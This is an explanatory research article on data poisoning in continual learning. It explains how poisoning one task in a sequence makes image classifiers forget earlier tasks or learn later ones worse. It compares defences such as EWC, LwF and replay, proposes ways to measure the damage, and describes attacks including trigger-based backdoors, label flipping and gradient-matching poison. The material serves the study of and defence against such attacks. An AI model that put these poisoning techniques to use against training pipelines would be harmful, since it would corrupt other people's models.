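# How a poisoned task affects earlier and later tasks in continual learning

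## Continual learning and the poisoned task

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to the data of earlier tasks. Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data so that a model trained on it performs worse or misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. When an attacker poisons one task in a continual learning sequence, the model may lose skills it had before that task and may learn later tasks less well.

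A typical experiment uses CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) split it into six tasks. Their network first learned 50 classes, then ten new ones at a time. It could not train on a task's photographs again after that task ended, but the final test covered all 100 classes. Training on all the classes at once gave 68.1% accuracy. Training in sequence, with no attacker, gave 48.8% with one well-known method for limiting forgetting and 33.9% with another.

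Most of that gap comes from catastrophic forgetting, which McCloskey and Cohen described in 1989. Training adjusts a network's weights to minimize error on the current data. If that data contains no photographs of the old classes, nothing keeps the weights near the values needed to recognize them. Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023) show an extreme case in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*. A network with no protection against forgetting learned handwritten digits two at a time, and its accuracy on each pair dropped rapidly to 0% after training moved on to the next.

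Stability is how well a model keeps its performance on tasks already learned, and plasticity is how well it can learn new ones. There is a trade-off between them. Freezing the weights gives perfect stability and no plasticity, ordinary training does roughly the reverse, and every continual learning method falls somewhere in between. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers first worked mostly on stability and turned to plasticity later. Research on poisoning has followed the same pattern, and most published attacks are designed to make a model forget earlier tasks.

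### Task-, domain- and class-incremental learning

How hard the problem is depends on whether the network is given the task each test image comes from. Suppose a network has learned the ten digits in five pairs (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on). In task-incremental learning, the network is given the pair along with the image, so it only has to decide between, say, 2 and 3, and guessing scores 50%. Each task often has its own output layer, called a head. In class-incremental learning, the network gets only the image and must choose among all the digits seen so far, so guessing scores 10% after all five pairs.

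In domain-incremental learning, the labels stay the same across tasks but the look of the inputs changes. *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) and most other papers define it this way. For example, *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) uses a version in which all tasks contain the same ten digits, rotated differently in each.

Class-incremental learning is the hardest setting because the network must distinguish between classes that it never saw together in training. A network that learned cats against dogs in one task and trucks against ships in another was never trained to tell cats from trucks. While it trains on trucks and ships, every correct answer is one of those two, so training pushes their outputs up and all the others down. This is why Kang's accuracies hit exactly zero. The network labels every image with a class from the current pair, even though it may well have kept some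 ability to tell a 0 from a 1.

### How the methods hold on to old tasks

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for moving the weights that mattered before. Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020), in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, write the objective for task $t$ as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_t(\theta)+\lambda\sum_i I_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

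Here $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the error on the current task, $\theta_i$ is a single weight, and $\theta_i^*$ is the value that weight had when the previous task ended. $I_i$ is the weight's importance, which EWC estimates from the squared derivative of the old task's error with respect to that weight. A weight counts as important if a small change to it would have changed the old error a lot. The penalty pulls every weight toward its old value, and pulls important weights harder. The regularization strength $\lambda$ scales this pull for all weights, so a larger value increases stability but reduces plasticity.

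*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) generalizes this to a penalty $\frac{1}{2}\|w-w_{t-1}\|^2_{H_t}$, where $w$ is the vector of all the weights and the matrix $H_t$ sets the stiffness in each direction. EWC is the case where $H_t$ is diagonal.

EWC does limit how far weights move. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) found that a small network's weights moved an average of 3.93 between tasks under EWC, against 9.52 under a method that replays stored examples. But keeping weights in place has limited benefit. In the clean runs of Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, EWC raised final accuracy on the first of five tasks from 80.6% to 90.3% when all tasks used the same ten digits with their pixels shuffled in different ways. When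 each task introduced two new digits, EWC raised it only from 40.2% to 43.2%. *Continual Learning* (2020), a thesis on replay, also finds that penalty methods fall short when tasks share no classes. In Pawlak's class-incremental runs on CIFAR-10 (ten classes of photographs, learned in pairs), EWC ended at 18.2%, compared with 93.1% for training on everything at once. A learner that ends at 18% has little accuracy left for an attack to remove, which matters when interpreting attack results on EWC.

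Learning without forgetting (LwF) leaves the weights free and constrains the outputs instead. Before a new task the trainer saves a copy of the model, $f_{\text{old}}$, and then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_t(\theta)+\lambda\sum_{x\in D_t} D\big(f_{\text{old}}(x),\,f_\theta(x)\big)$$

where $D$ measures how far the new model's outputs for the old classes have strayed from the saved copy's. Say the new task contains wolves, and the saved copy, which has never seen one, rates a wolf photograph as 70% dog and 20% fox. The new model has to learn "wolf" while still giving roughly those proportions on its old outputs. The catch is that $x$ ranges over $D_t$, the new task's data. LwF has no old photographs, so it rehearses old knowledge on new ones, and whoever supplies the new task also supplies the material for the rehearsal.

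EWC and LwF are both exemplar-free, meaning that they store no examples from earlier tasks. Trainers choose such methods when privacy rules or limited storage stop them from keeping old data. Replay methods do bring old examples back, either from a small store or from a generative model that imitates the earlier tasks. Liu and Ditzler give the objective for generative replay as

$$r\,\mathcal{L}(D_t)+(1-r)\,\mathcal{L}(D_g)$$

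with $D_g$ the generated examples and $r$ usually set to $1/t$, so that by the fifth task the new data carries only a fifth of the weight. Replay makes old and new classes compete in the same training step, which is exactly what class-incremental learning otherwise lacks. It also adds machinery that somebody can tamper with. Sharshar and colleagues consider an insider who changes no data at all and only picks which stored examples the model gets to see again.

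The remaining family gives each task its own part of the network. One example is the dynamically expandable representation (DER), one of the methods Kluss and Bunzel (2026) attack in *Catastrophic Learning*. DER adds a new feature extractor, the part of the network that turns an image into a description, for every new task. The trainer freezes the earlier extractors and joins the new one's output to theirs, so the old features cannot drift, but the network grows with every task.

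### Poisoning, and what a sequence changes

Poisoning happens during training, unlike attacks that only disguise an input to a trained model. Liu and Ditzler cite work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker could poison web-scale datasets for under $60. Pawlak and colleagues, following a survey by Cinà and colleagues, classify poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal.

An indiscriminate attack tries to lower a model's overall accuracy, while a targeted attack spoils its answers only on chosen inputs. In continual learning, the target can be an entire earlier task. Han and colleagues alter the newest task so that the model forgets one earlier task of their choice. *BrainWash*, by Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023), attacks all the earlier tasks together.

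In a backdoor attack, poisoned data trains the model to respond to a hidden mark, called a trigger. Umer and colleagues put a small grey square in the corner of 1% of the training images and gave those images a false label. The model still classified clean images well but failed on test images when the attacker added the square. In *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, Umer and Polikar (2022) later made the trigger invisible to the eye.

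A backdoor mostly leaves accuracy on clean data intact, so it is a different kind of harm from the loss of stability or plasticity. But backdoor techniques can also cause that loss. Kang and colleagues plant triggers that a generative model fails to reproduce, so the replayed data keeps the false labels without the triggers. Training on this data makes the classifier unlearn the old task, and the attack needs no trigger at test time.

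Training on tasks in sequence mainly changes the share of the data an attacker can control. Pawlak and colleagues imagine a trainer who gets data from several suppliers and turns each delivery into a task. A single supplier may then fill a whole task, whereas in ordinary training its images would be mixed with everyone else's. If CIFAR-100 is split into tasks of ten classes, an attacker who corrupts every image in one task poisons 100% of that task but only 10% of all the training images. With 50 equal tasks, the attacker would still poison the whole task but only 2% of the total. Kluss and Bunzel give the example of a cancer detector that its owners update with a small batch of images whenever researchers identify a new type of cancer. One laboratory could plausibly supply that entire batch. These arguments are based on how such systems would plausibly run, and Pawlak and colleagues cite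 no actual incident.

When the poison is concentrated in one task, an exemplar-free method has no clean examples to counteract the bad ones while it trains on that task. Most standard defenses look for a few odd examples among many good ones, so they work poorly when the whole batch is odd. The trainer also cannot easily check the old skills because, as Han and colleagues stress, the old data is gone.

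### What the attacker has to know

Published attacks differ a good deal in what they demand. Pawlak and colleagues compare them in a table, recording whether each attacker reaches the data of one task or several and whether the attacker can use the trained model. The attack papers themselves support a more detailed version:

| Attack | Needs the trained model? | Needs data from other tasks? | Tasks altered |
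|---|---|---|---|
| Umer and colleagues | No | No, when altering a single task | One, two or four of five |
| Han and colleagues | Yes | Yes, all earlier tasks | The newest |
| Liu and Ditzler | Only in the strongest version | Yes, from the earlier task under attack | The last two of five |
| Kang and colleagues | No | No | Every task, as it arrives |
| Abbasi and colleagues | Yes | No | The newest |
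| Pawlak and colleagues | No | No | One |
| Kluss and Bunzel | For four of six attacks | A label from another task; for three attacks, a later task's images too | One |

The original table is correct for Han and Abbasi. Abbasi's attacker has no data from earlier tasks but approximately reconstructs it from the model's weights. This attacker does not need to know which continual learning method the victim uses, whereas Han's attacker uses that knowledge.

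Some of Pawlak and colleagues' other entries need qualifying. They list Umer's attack as needing several tasks, but in one of its three scenarios the attacker tampers with only the last task. They list Kang's as needing a single task, but that attacker poisons every task, one at a time. They list *PACOL* as requiring the trained model, as they do its predecessor, which Li and Ditzler (2022) presented in *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks*. (*PACOL*'s title page gives the first author as Liu, while other papers cite Li.) However, *PACOL* has weaker versions that train a stand-in model instead. All its versions need data from the old task that the attacker wants the model to forget.

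The settings listed in the table are even less reliable. Pawlak and colleagues mark all the earlier attacks as task-incremental and their own as the only class-incremental one. But Kang's unprotected network scores 0% on old tasks because it can answer with labels from the wrong task. Liu and Ditzler use the term "task incremental" for a model that predicts classes without knowing the task. Han's clean EWC run gets 12.5% on one pair of digits, which is hard to explain if the network knows the pair and has only two answers to choose from. So the claim to be first in class-incremental learning looks doubtful.

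The claim about the attacker's knowledge is better supported. Among these attacks, only Pawlak's harms performance on clean data by altering a single task, without access to the model or to data from any other task. Umer's single-task scenario comes closest, but it also requires the attacker to add the trigger to the test images.

Kluss and Bunzel say their attacker needs the data of at least one task and at least one label from another, but half of their attacks require more. One replaces the poisoned task's images with images from the later task that the attack is meant to disrupt, and two others first train a copy of the model on that later task. An attacker would need the later task's data before the trainer reaches it, which is possible if the data is public.

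Pawlak and colleagues call their assumptions the most realistic. That seems right for an outside supplier, but the attacker has to make up for knowing less by poisoning more data. Their attack works only when it corrupts nearly every image in at least half of the task's classes, while Liu and Ditzler insert between 1% and 5% of poisoned examples. Assuming access to the model is also fairly realistic, because many trainers start from weights that anyone can download. An attacker who knows which weights they used has much of what Abbasi's method requires.

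Nearly all of this evidence comes from small image benchmarks. MNIST's handwritten digits are 28 by 28 pixels, CIFAR images are 32 by 32, and the Tiny ImageNet images that Pawlak and colleagues used in their largest tests are 64 by 64. Guo and colleagues do include text backdoors triggered by certain words. Abbasi and colleagues motivate their attack with large language models that developers keep updating on new web data, but they attack image classifiers.

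## Measuring damage to earlier and later tasks

Damage to both earlier and later tasks can be measured from one table of test scores. After training on each task, the experimenter tests the model on every task and records the results as a new row. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) proposed this accuracy matrix, and *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) still uses it almost unchanged. The entry $A(t,i)$ is the accuracy on clean test data from task $i$ after training on task $t$. In column $i$, the diagonal entry $A(i,i)$ is the accuracy when the model has just learned task $i$, the entries below it are the accuracies after training on later tasks, and the entries above it are the accuracies before the model trained on task $i$.

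Measuring an attack requires two matrices, $A_{\text{clean}}$ from the clean run and $A_{\text{pois}}$ from the poisoned run. The runs should share their task order, starting weights and random choices, so that they are identical through task $p-1$ and any later difference comes from the poison.

### Four damage scores

Suppose there are $T$ tasks and the attacker poisons the one at position $p$. The average damage to earlier tasks, just after the poisoned task and again at the end of the sequence, is

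$$E_{\text{now}}=\frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{i<p}\big[A_{\text{clean}}(p,i)-A_{\text{pois}}(p,i)\big]$$

$$E_{\text{end}}=\frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{i<p}\big[A_{\text{clean}}(T,i)-A_{\text{pois}}(T,i)\big]$$

Later tasks do not exist yet at poisoning time, so the first moment to test each of them is just after the model has trained on it:

$$L_{\text{first}}=\frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{i>p}\big[A_{\text{clean}}(i,i)-A_{\text{pois}}(i,i)\big]$$

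$$L_{\text{end}}=\frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{i>p}\big[A_{\text{clean}}(T,i)-A_{\text{pois}}(T,i)\big]$$

A positive score means harm. All four leave out the poisoned task itself, which usually does badly simply because its training data was bad.

Subtracting the third score from the fourth and regrouping the terms gives

$$L_{\text{end}}-L_{\text{first}}=\frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{i>p}\Big(\big[A_{\text{pois}}(i,i)-A_{\text{pois}}(T,i)\big]-\big[A_{\text{clean}}(i,i)-A_{\text{clean}}(T,i)\big]\Big)$$

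The first bracket is how much of task $i$ the poisoned model forgot after learning it, and the second is how much the clean model forgot. The difference is the extra forgetting of later tasks in the poisoned model. Two attacks with the same $L_{\text{end}}$ can work quite differently. One might cause a loss of plasticity, leaving the model unable to learn task 5 properly, while the other lets the model learn task 5 as usual but forget it during task 6.

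Published tables rarely show whether a later task was learned poorly or forgotten afterward. Pawlak and colleagues report three of the four scores, more than most, but they omit the accuracy of later tasks when first learned. Their main CIFAR-100 runs poison the fourth of six tasks, so the later-task average covers tasks 5 and 6. Task 6 is the last task, so its final accuracy is also its accuracy when first learned. For task 5, a low final accuracy could mean poor learning or forgetting during training on task 6. Abbasi and colleagues poison the last task, so their experiments have no later tasks to measure.

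For earlier tasks, $E_{\text{end}}$ can be smaller than $E_{\text{now}}$ even if the poisoned model never recovers anything, because a clean model also forgets.

### Backward transfer and forgetting

Most papers summarize a single matrix instead of comparing two. The usual summary is backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define as

$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big[A(T,i)-A(i,i)\big]$$

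Backward transfer (BWT) is the average change in accuracy on past tasks from when the model first learned them to the end of training, and a negative value means forgetting. It measures attack damage to earlier tasks well. The model learned those tasks before the poison arrived, so $A(i,i)$, the accuracy on task $i$ just after learning it, is the same in the clean and poisoned runs. Subtracting one run's BWT from the other's cancels this term and leaves the average change in final accuracy caused by the poison. In one of Abbasi's attacks on EWC, BWT on ten CIFAR-100 tasks went from −5.2 to −29.1, so the nine earlier tasks lost an average of 23.9 points to the poison.

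For later tasks the starting point moves too, and BWT can then mislead badly. Here is an invented example. An attacker poisons task 3 of six, and we follow task 4:

| Task 4 (invented numbers) | Clean run | Poisoned run |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when first learned | 80% | 62% |
| Final accuracy | 60% | 52% |
| Forgetting, in points | 20 | 10 |
| Forgetting, as a share of accuracy when first learned | 25% | 16% |

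The poisoned model is less accurate on task 4 at both measurements, first by 18 points and later by 8. Its forgetting is half as large because its accuracy was lower to begin with. Someone who looked only at BWT would conclude that the attack protected task 4. *Learning with Unlearning* defines stability as $1+\text{BWT}$, which would rise from 0.80 to 0.90 on this task alone.

The same thing happens in the average over all tasks. Writing $F_p$ for the extra forgetting of the poisoned task itself, the fall in BWT between the two runs is

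$$\text{BWT}_{\text{clean}}-\text{BWT}_{\text{pois}}=\frac{(p-1)\,E_{\text{end}}+F_p+(T-p)\,(L_{\text{end}}-L_{\text{first}})}{T-1}$$

Because $L_{\text{first}}$ has a minus sign, an attack looks milder the more it hampers the initial learning of later tasks, for a given final accuracy.

$F_p$ can be negative for the same reason, and it was in at least one real experiment. When Pawlak and colleagues corrupted every image in the fourth CIFAR-100 task with a mix of five distortions, a model using LwF reached 37.1% accuracy on that task, compared with 78.9% in the clean run. By the end, accuracy had fallen to 28.7% in the poisoned run and 61.7% in the clean run. The poisoned run therefore showed less forgetting (8.4 points, compared with 17.2), even though its accuracy on the task was much lower both times.

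Dividing forgetting by the starting accuracy does not fix this. In the invented example, relative forgetting also drops, from 25% to 16%, so the attack would still look helpful. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) use this relative measure in *The Importance of Being Lazy*. They argue that raw forgetting depends on how well the model learned in the first place and has led earlier work to wrong conclusions. The relative measure does make networks of different ability easier to compare.

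Average forgetting, from Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, starts from a task's best past accuracy:

$$F=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\Big[\max_{t<T}A(t,i)-A(T,i)\Big]$$

Suppose a model's accuracy on its first task is 70%, 80%, 60% and 50% after each of four tasks. Backward transfer (BWT) compares the final score with the first, which gives a loss of 20 points. Forgetting compares it with the earlier peak of 80%, which gives a loss of 30. If clean tasks improved an older skill before a poisoning attack, BWT would therefore understate the loss. Measuring forgetting doesn't solve the problem with later tasks, because a poisoned model that learns them poorly also has a lower peak.

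Lopez-Paz and Ranzato recommend preferring the model with the higher BWT only when two models have similar average accuracy. Their results on rotated digits, after one pass through the data, show why. A set of separate small networks, one per task, had a BWT of zero because training one could not affect another, but its average accuracy was 56%. A shared network with a separate input layer for each task had a BWT of −0.02 and an average accuracy of 76%.

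Papers also define "backward transfer" differently. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022) uses the term for the average of all the entries below the diagonal, without subtracting $A(i,i)$. Under that definition, a clean model scores well above zero, and a model that learned nothing scores poorly. The two definitions can rank the same pair of runs in opposite orders, so a reader has to check the formula before comparing papers.

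### Forward transfer and intransigence

If BWT says little about learning, forward transfer sounds like the natural complement. In the original definition it is

$$\text{FWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\big[A(i-1,i)-b_i\big]$$

where $b_i$ is the accuracy of a randomly initialized network on task $i$. The model takes the test for task $i$ before training on it, so FWT measures a head start. That makes sense if all the tasks contain the same ten digits at different angles, because practice on one angle may help with the next. But as Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, point out, it is trivially zero when the tasks share no labels. A network that has never seen a truck cannot answer "truck", however quickly it might learn to. In class-incremental learning, then, an attack could ruin a model's ability to learn and leave FWT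 unchanged.

Intransigence comes closer. Chaudhry and colleagues define it as the shortfall against a reference model:

$$I_i=A^{*}(i)-A(i,i)$$

Here $A^{*}(i)$ is the accuracy on task $i$ of a model trained on the data of tasks 1 to $i$ together. High intransigence means that the continual learner learned the task less well than this jointly trained model did. If both runs use the same clean reference, $A^{*}(i)$ cancels, and the rise in average intransigence over the later tasks equals $L_{\text{first}}$.

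The reference has to be clean, however. A literal reading of the definition would train it on the same data as the continual learner, poison included, and the results can then be absurd. On the third CIFAR-10 task in Pawlak's experiments, joint training reached 95.2% and LwF 67.2%, so intransigence was 28 points. After the attacker had corrupted every image in that task, LwF scored 56.3% and joint training 0.2%. Measured against the poisoned reference, LwF's intransigence would be −56 points, as if the attack had made it a brilliant learner. (Joint training probably does so badly because it learns to associate those two classes with the corruption itself, and the clean test images do not have it.)

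BWT doesn't measure how good the first test result was, and intransigence doesn't measure what happens after it, so the two should be reported together. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) reports both, along with average forgetting, relative forgetting and the mean of the diagonal, which it calls learning accuracy. In the invented example, learning accuracy would have revealed the attack immediately.

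### When weakened classes make later tasks look better

Even the four damage scores can mislead in class-incremental learning, because there a task's accuracy depends partly on the other tasks. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, split the model's probability for a class into two factors:

$$P(\text{class})=P(\text{class}\mid\text{task})\times P(\text{task})$$

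To recognize a truck, the model must place the image in the right task and then pick the truck from that task's classes. Suppose poison lowers the probability of picking the right class within the task from 0.8 to 0.7, but also weakens the old classes so much that the probability of choosing the right task rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The product of the two probabilities rises from 0.40 to 0.49. Accuracy on the later task would probably rise too, although the model has become worse at telling that task's classes apart.

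Something like this may have happened in one of Pawlak's CIFAR-10 runs with EWC. After the attack, final accuracy on the later tasks rose from 24.0% to 29.5%, while accuracy on the poisoned task fell from 20.0% to 4.2%. The network may have stopped giving the poisoned task's labels to clean images, so that some of those images went to the right class instead. That seems more likely than two classes of corrupted photographs teaching the network to recognize the next four classes better. The joint-training runs slightly support this explanation. They had no task sequence, and so no forgetting, but accuracy on the other classes still rose by 0.7 points when accuracy on the poisoned classes collapsed.

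Old classes are usually at a disadvantage even without an attacker, because a network tends to assign images from any task to the newest one. Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-incremental learning*, call this tendency task-recency bias. *New Insights on Relieving Task-Recency Bias for Online Class Incremental Learning* (2023) finds this bias even in a method that replays stored examples, with a gap between new and old classes that widens as tasks accumulate.

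This bias also inflates the diagonal of the matrix, which holds the accuracy on each task right after training on it, when the bias favors that task's classes. *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (2025) shows accuracies that are much higher on the diagonal and drop sharply after the next task. Freezing the output weights of classes absent from the current task removed much of the effect. So much of the forgetting measured by BWT can come from a shift in the output layer, while the underlying features remain largely usable.

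The remedy is to fill in the matrix twice, once scoring each image among all the classes seen so far and once only among those of its own task. If poison raises a later task's accuracy among all classes but not within the task, the likely reason is weaker competition from other tasks' classes. If both rise, the model learned the task better. The all-class score is still needed because a deployed class-incremental model must choose among all the classes it has seen, so confusion between tasks is real damage.

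### Testing plasticity on a held-out task

Tasks also differ in difficulty, which makes it harder to tell whether the damage to learning fades over later tasks. If poisoning lowers the score on task 4 by 12 points when that task is first learned, and the score on task 6 by only 3, the model may have recovered, or task 6 may be so easy that even a damaged network learns it. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) therefore treats a falling learning score as a sign of plasticity loss only across tasks of equal difficulty. Difficulty matters less when comparing clean and poisoned runs on a single task, because both runs use the same test.

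One partial correction is to rescale the scores on each task. *ARROW* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, sets random performance on a task to 0 and the performance of an agent trained on that task alone to 1. A loss of 0.1 is then a tenth of the gap between the two. But rescaling cannot show damage on a task so easy that every model ends with a perfect score, even if some models took longer to learn it.

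Inamdar and colleagues trained networks with six methods on sequences of up to 20 tasks, and all six had almost the same accuracy right after training on each task. When they then gave each saved model just ten examples from tasks it had not reached yet, the methods differed greatly. EWC in particular adapted less and less well as the longer sequences went on, even though it had looked as plastic as the rest when judged by accuracy right after training.

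The cleaner solution is to keep the test task the same throughout. In *Can Scale Save Us from Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on eight languages in turn, from English to Russian, with 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, and discarded it. The original was never trained on Vietnamese, so the language was new to the model at every test. They scored each copy by the area under its error curve on held-out text, which is larger when the copy learns slowly, even if it eventually reaches the same error. All the models, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese, and the smaller ones generally did so earlier.

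That study had no attacker, but its procedure can be applied directly to poisoning. An experimenter would copy the clean and the poisoned model at the same points in the sequence, train each copy on the same held-out task for the same number of steps, and compare the curves. Repeating this after each later task would show whether the gap closes, and because the held-out task stays the same, a change of task would not affect the comparison. The procedure requires a lot of training data, since each Vietnamese test used as much as one of the eight tasks in the cycle.

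The test also mixes plasticity with transfer. The 314-million-parameter model at first became more than 1.5% better at learning Vietnamese, presumably because the other languages helped. When the experimenters tested more often, the results varied with the language that had come last. English helped most and Japanese least, and these differences often hid the small effect they were looking for, so they tested only after Russian, Chinese and German. In a poisoning experiment, both runs would be at the same place in the sequence, which would remove most of this noise. Some would remain, because the poisoned task may prepare the model better or worse for the held-out task than the clean version does.

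The copy can be trained with or without EWC's penalty. Chen (2023), in *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?*, argues that a measure of forward transfer should not include the restrictions placed on a continual learner to protect old tasks. On this view, the copy should train without the penalty, so that the test measures how useful the network's features are. But poison could also leave the features intact and still make learning harder, for example by causing EWC to rate the wrong weights as important and hold them in place. Training one copy with the penalty and another without it would distinguish this effect from damage to the features.

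A similar test works for earlier tasks. Inamdar and colleagues gave their saved models five examples from tasks they had already learned, and the models regained most of the lost accuracy. Even a network with no protection against forgetting, whose accuracy had often fallen close to chance, did nearly as well as methods that replay stored data. The gain was much larger than on tasks the networks had never seen, so the networks were recovering old knowledge and not just learning quickly. We therefore can't tell from a high $E_{\text{end}}$ whether the poison destroyed the old skills or only made them hard to reach, but a few saved examples would be enough to find out.

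## How a poisoned task erases what was learned before it

How much a new task damages old ones depends more on the direction in which the weights change than on how far they move. Suppose the weights are at a minimum of the old tasks' loss, the error measure that training reduces. If training then changes them by a small amount $u$, a vector with one entry per weight, the old loss rises by about

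$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,u^\top Q\,u$$

The matrix $Q$ is the curvature of the old loss, meaning how sharply it bends upward in each direction.

Suppose a network has only two weights, and the old task's loss has a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. Changing the first weight by 1 raises that loss by 5. Changing the second by 1 raises it by 0.05, and the second would have to change by 10 to raise it by 5.

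Real networks usually have many flat directions and far fewer steep ones, so they can often learn a new task without forgetting much. But nothing in the new task's loss keeps training out of the steep directions, and any weight change in those directions causes forgetting. Poison designed to cause forgetting pushes more of the change into them. The total distance the weights move is therefore a poor measure of damage. In Guo and colleagues' network, the weights moved less than half as far under EWC as under replay, but much of the movement under replay may have been in flat directions.

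The formula is only a local approximation. After several tasks the weights are no longer at the minimum for each old task, so some weight changes improve an old task instead of harming it. The formula also describes loss, while most papers report accuracy. Accuracy drops only when the network's top answer changes, so the loss can rise for a while before accuracy drops.

### The gap in EWC's protection

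EWC's importance values are meant to stand in for $Q$, but there is only one value per weight. In the penalty as Liu and Ditzler write it, each weight contributes separately, and no term covers two weights moving together. That is enough in the example above, where the steep direction is a single weight. Now turn the two directions by 45 degrees, so that the curvature is 10 when both weights rise together and 0.1 when one rises as the other falls:

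$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}5.05 & 4.95\\ 4.95 & 5.05\end{pmatrix}$$

Even if EWC estimates the diagonal perfectly, it keeps the two 5.05s and drops the 4.95s. It then estimates that any weight change of length 1 raises the earlier task's loss by about 2.5. When both weights change by the same amount, the true increase is 5 if they move in the same direction and 0.05 if they move in opposite directions. EWC's penalty is therefore about half what it should be in the steep direction and about fifty times too large in the flat one.

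The diagonal approximation can underestimate curvature much more in a bigger network. If a thousand equally important weights affect the old tasks only through their sum, the true curvature along that shared direction is a thousand times the diagonal estimate. A larger regularization strength would make up for this, but it would also penalize changes along the flat directions, which the network needs for learning the new task.

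### Which changes to the data do most harm

In Proposition 2.4, Hu and Duan show how noise that an attacker adds to the training data changes the weights, assuming the noise averages to zero. To second order, the harm depends on three things: how strongly the noise changes the gradient of the new task's loss, how far the weights move in response, and how sharply the combined loss of all tasks so far curves in the direction they move. The curvature of the new task's loss and the regularizer both limit the movement. An attacker with a fixed noise budget does the most harm by putting all of it into the data direction where these factors together are largest.

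The two-weight example shows why the regularizer matters here. Say the new task has a curvature of 1 in every direction, and its clean version would leave the weights where they are. The poison adds a constant pull of size 1, either along the steep direction or along the flat one. The old loss then rises by these amounts:

| Penalty | Pull along the steep direction | Pull along the flat direction |
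|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.05 |
| Diagonal of $Q$, as in EWC | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| Full $Q$ | 0.04 | 0.04 |

EWC removes most of the damage, but the steep direction is still a much better target for the attacker. With the full matrix, the attacker would gain nothing by choosing one direction over the other.

Hu and Duan's result counts the loss on the poisoned task as well as forgetting. In the bottom row of the table, the two pulls do equal harm to the old tasks. But the pull along the flat direction moves the weights ten times as far and does much more harm to the poisoned task, so under the proposition it would count as ten times worse overall.

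The result is exact only for losses that are at most quadratic. Other losses leave extra terms, and as the proposition is written, one of these shrinks no faster than the main term as the noise gets smaller. Hu and Duan argue that the extra terms should be small in networks with far more weights than they need, because training barely moves those weights from their starting values. This argument seems less reliable for attacks that cut accuracy by 20 or 30 points. When the noise consistently shifts the data in one direction, there is a further term that depends on how far the model has already drifted from the best weights for the old tasks.

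### Label flipping and gradient matching

The attacks published from 2022 to 2024, before this theory, relied on trial and optimization to find harmful directions. The crudest, label flipping, adds old images with wrong labels to the new task's data. Training on a handwritten 3 labeled as a 7 directly changes the network's answers on old images, so the weights move mostly in directions where the old task's loss rises steeply.

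Li and Ditzler used label flipping as a point of comparison in 2022. Their network learned handwritten digits, then pictures of clothing, then Japanese characters. They added digits with flipped labels to both later tasks at a rate of 10%, which cut EWC's final accuracy on clean digits from 66.7% to 4.8%. Not all of that drop is forgetting in the usual sense, because the flipped examples train the network to give wrong answers, which it could do while still telling the digits apart.

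Label flipping requires putting old images into the new task, where they look out of place. Li and Ditzler's own attack instead alters some of the new task's images and leaves their labels correct. The altered images are designed to produce a gradient that points in the same direction as the one from old images with flipped labels. Training data affects gradient descent only through the gradient, so a perfect match would do the same damage as label flipping.

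In practice the match was far from perfect. With 15% of the later tasks' data poisoned, EWC's accuracy on digits fell to 53.3%. Its accuracy on the poisoned tasks changed little, from 40.6% to 39.2% on clothing and from 82.1% to 83.3% on Japanese characters, so a trainer who checked only those tasks would have seen nothing unusual. At 20%, the paper gives identical figures for EWC and a variant, online EWC, to two decimal places on all three tasks, which is probably a copying error.

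When the tasks were rotated versions of the same digits, EWC lost only 6 points on the first task at a 20% poisoning rate, from 73.2% to 67.1%. Synaptic intelligence, another penalty method, lost 14 points, from 59.0% to 44.8%. It rates each weight by how much changing it reduced the error during training. Li and Ditzler suggest that EWC held up better because it stores separate importance values for each task. Label flipping again did more damage, cutting EWC's accuracy on the first task to 34.0%, but accuracy on the second task rose from 81.2% to 87.3%. The network may have learned the second rotation better because it no longer had to give correct answers on the first.

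Liu and Ditzler refined the attack in 2023 under the name PACOL. They matched gradients at a series of points along a simulated training run instead of at a single point, so that the poison would keep working as the weights changed. They also used less of it, poisoning at most 5% of the data in the last two of five tasks. These are the final accuracies on the first task, again with rotated digits:

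| Method | Clean | PACOL, attacker has the model | PACOL, attacker uses a stand-in | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 63.2% | 55.7% | 59.6% | 33.0% |
| Online EWC | 64.8% | 52.3% | 59.2% | 32.4% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 54.5% | 42.4% | 47.0% | 21.4% |
| Generative replay | 93.3% | 83.4% | 87.0% | 16.5% |

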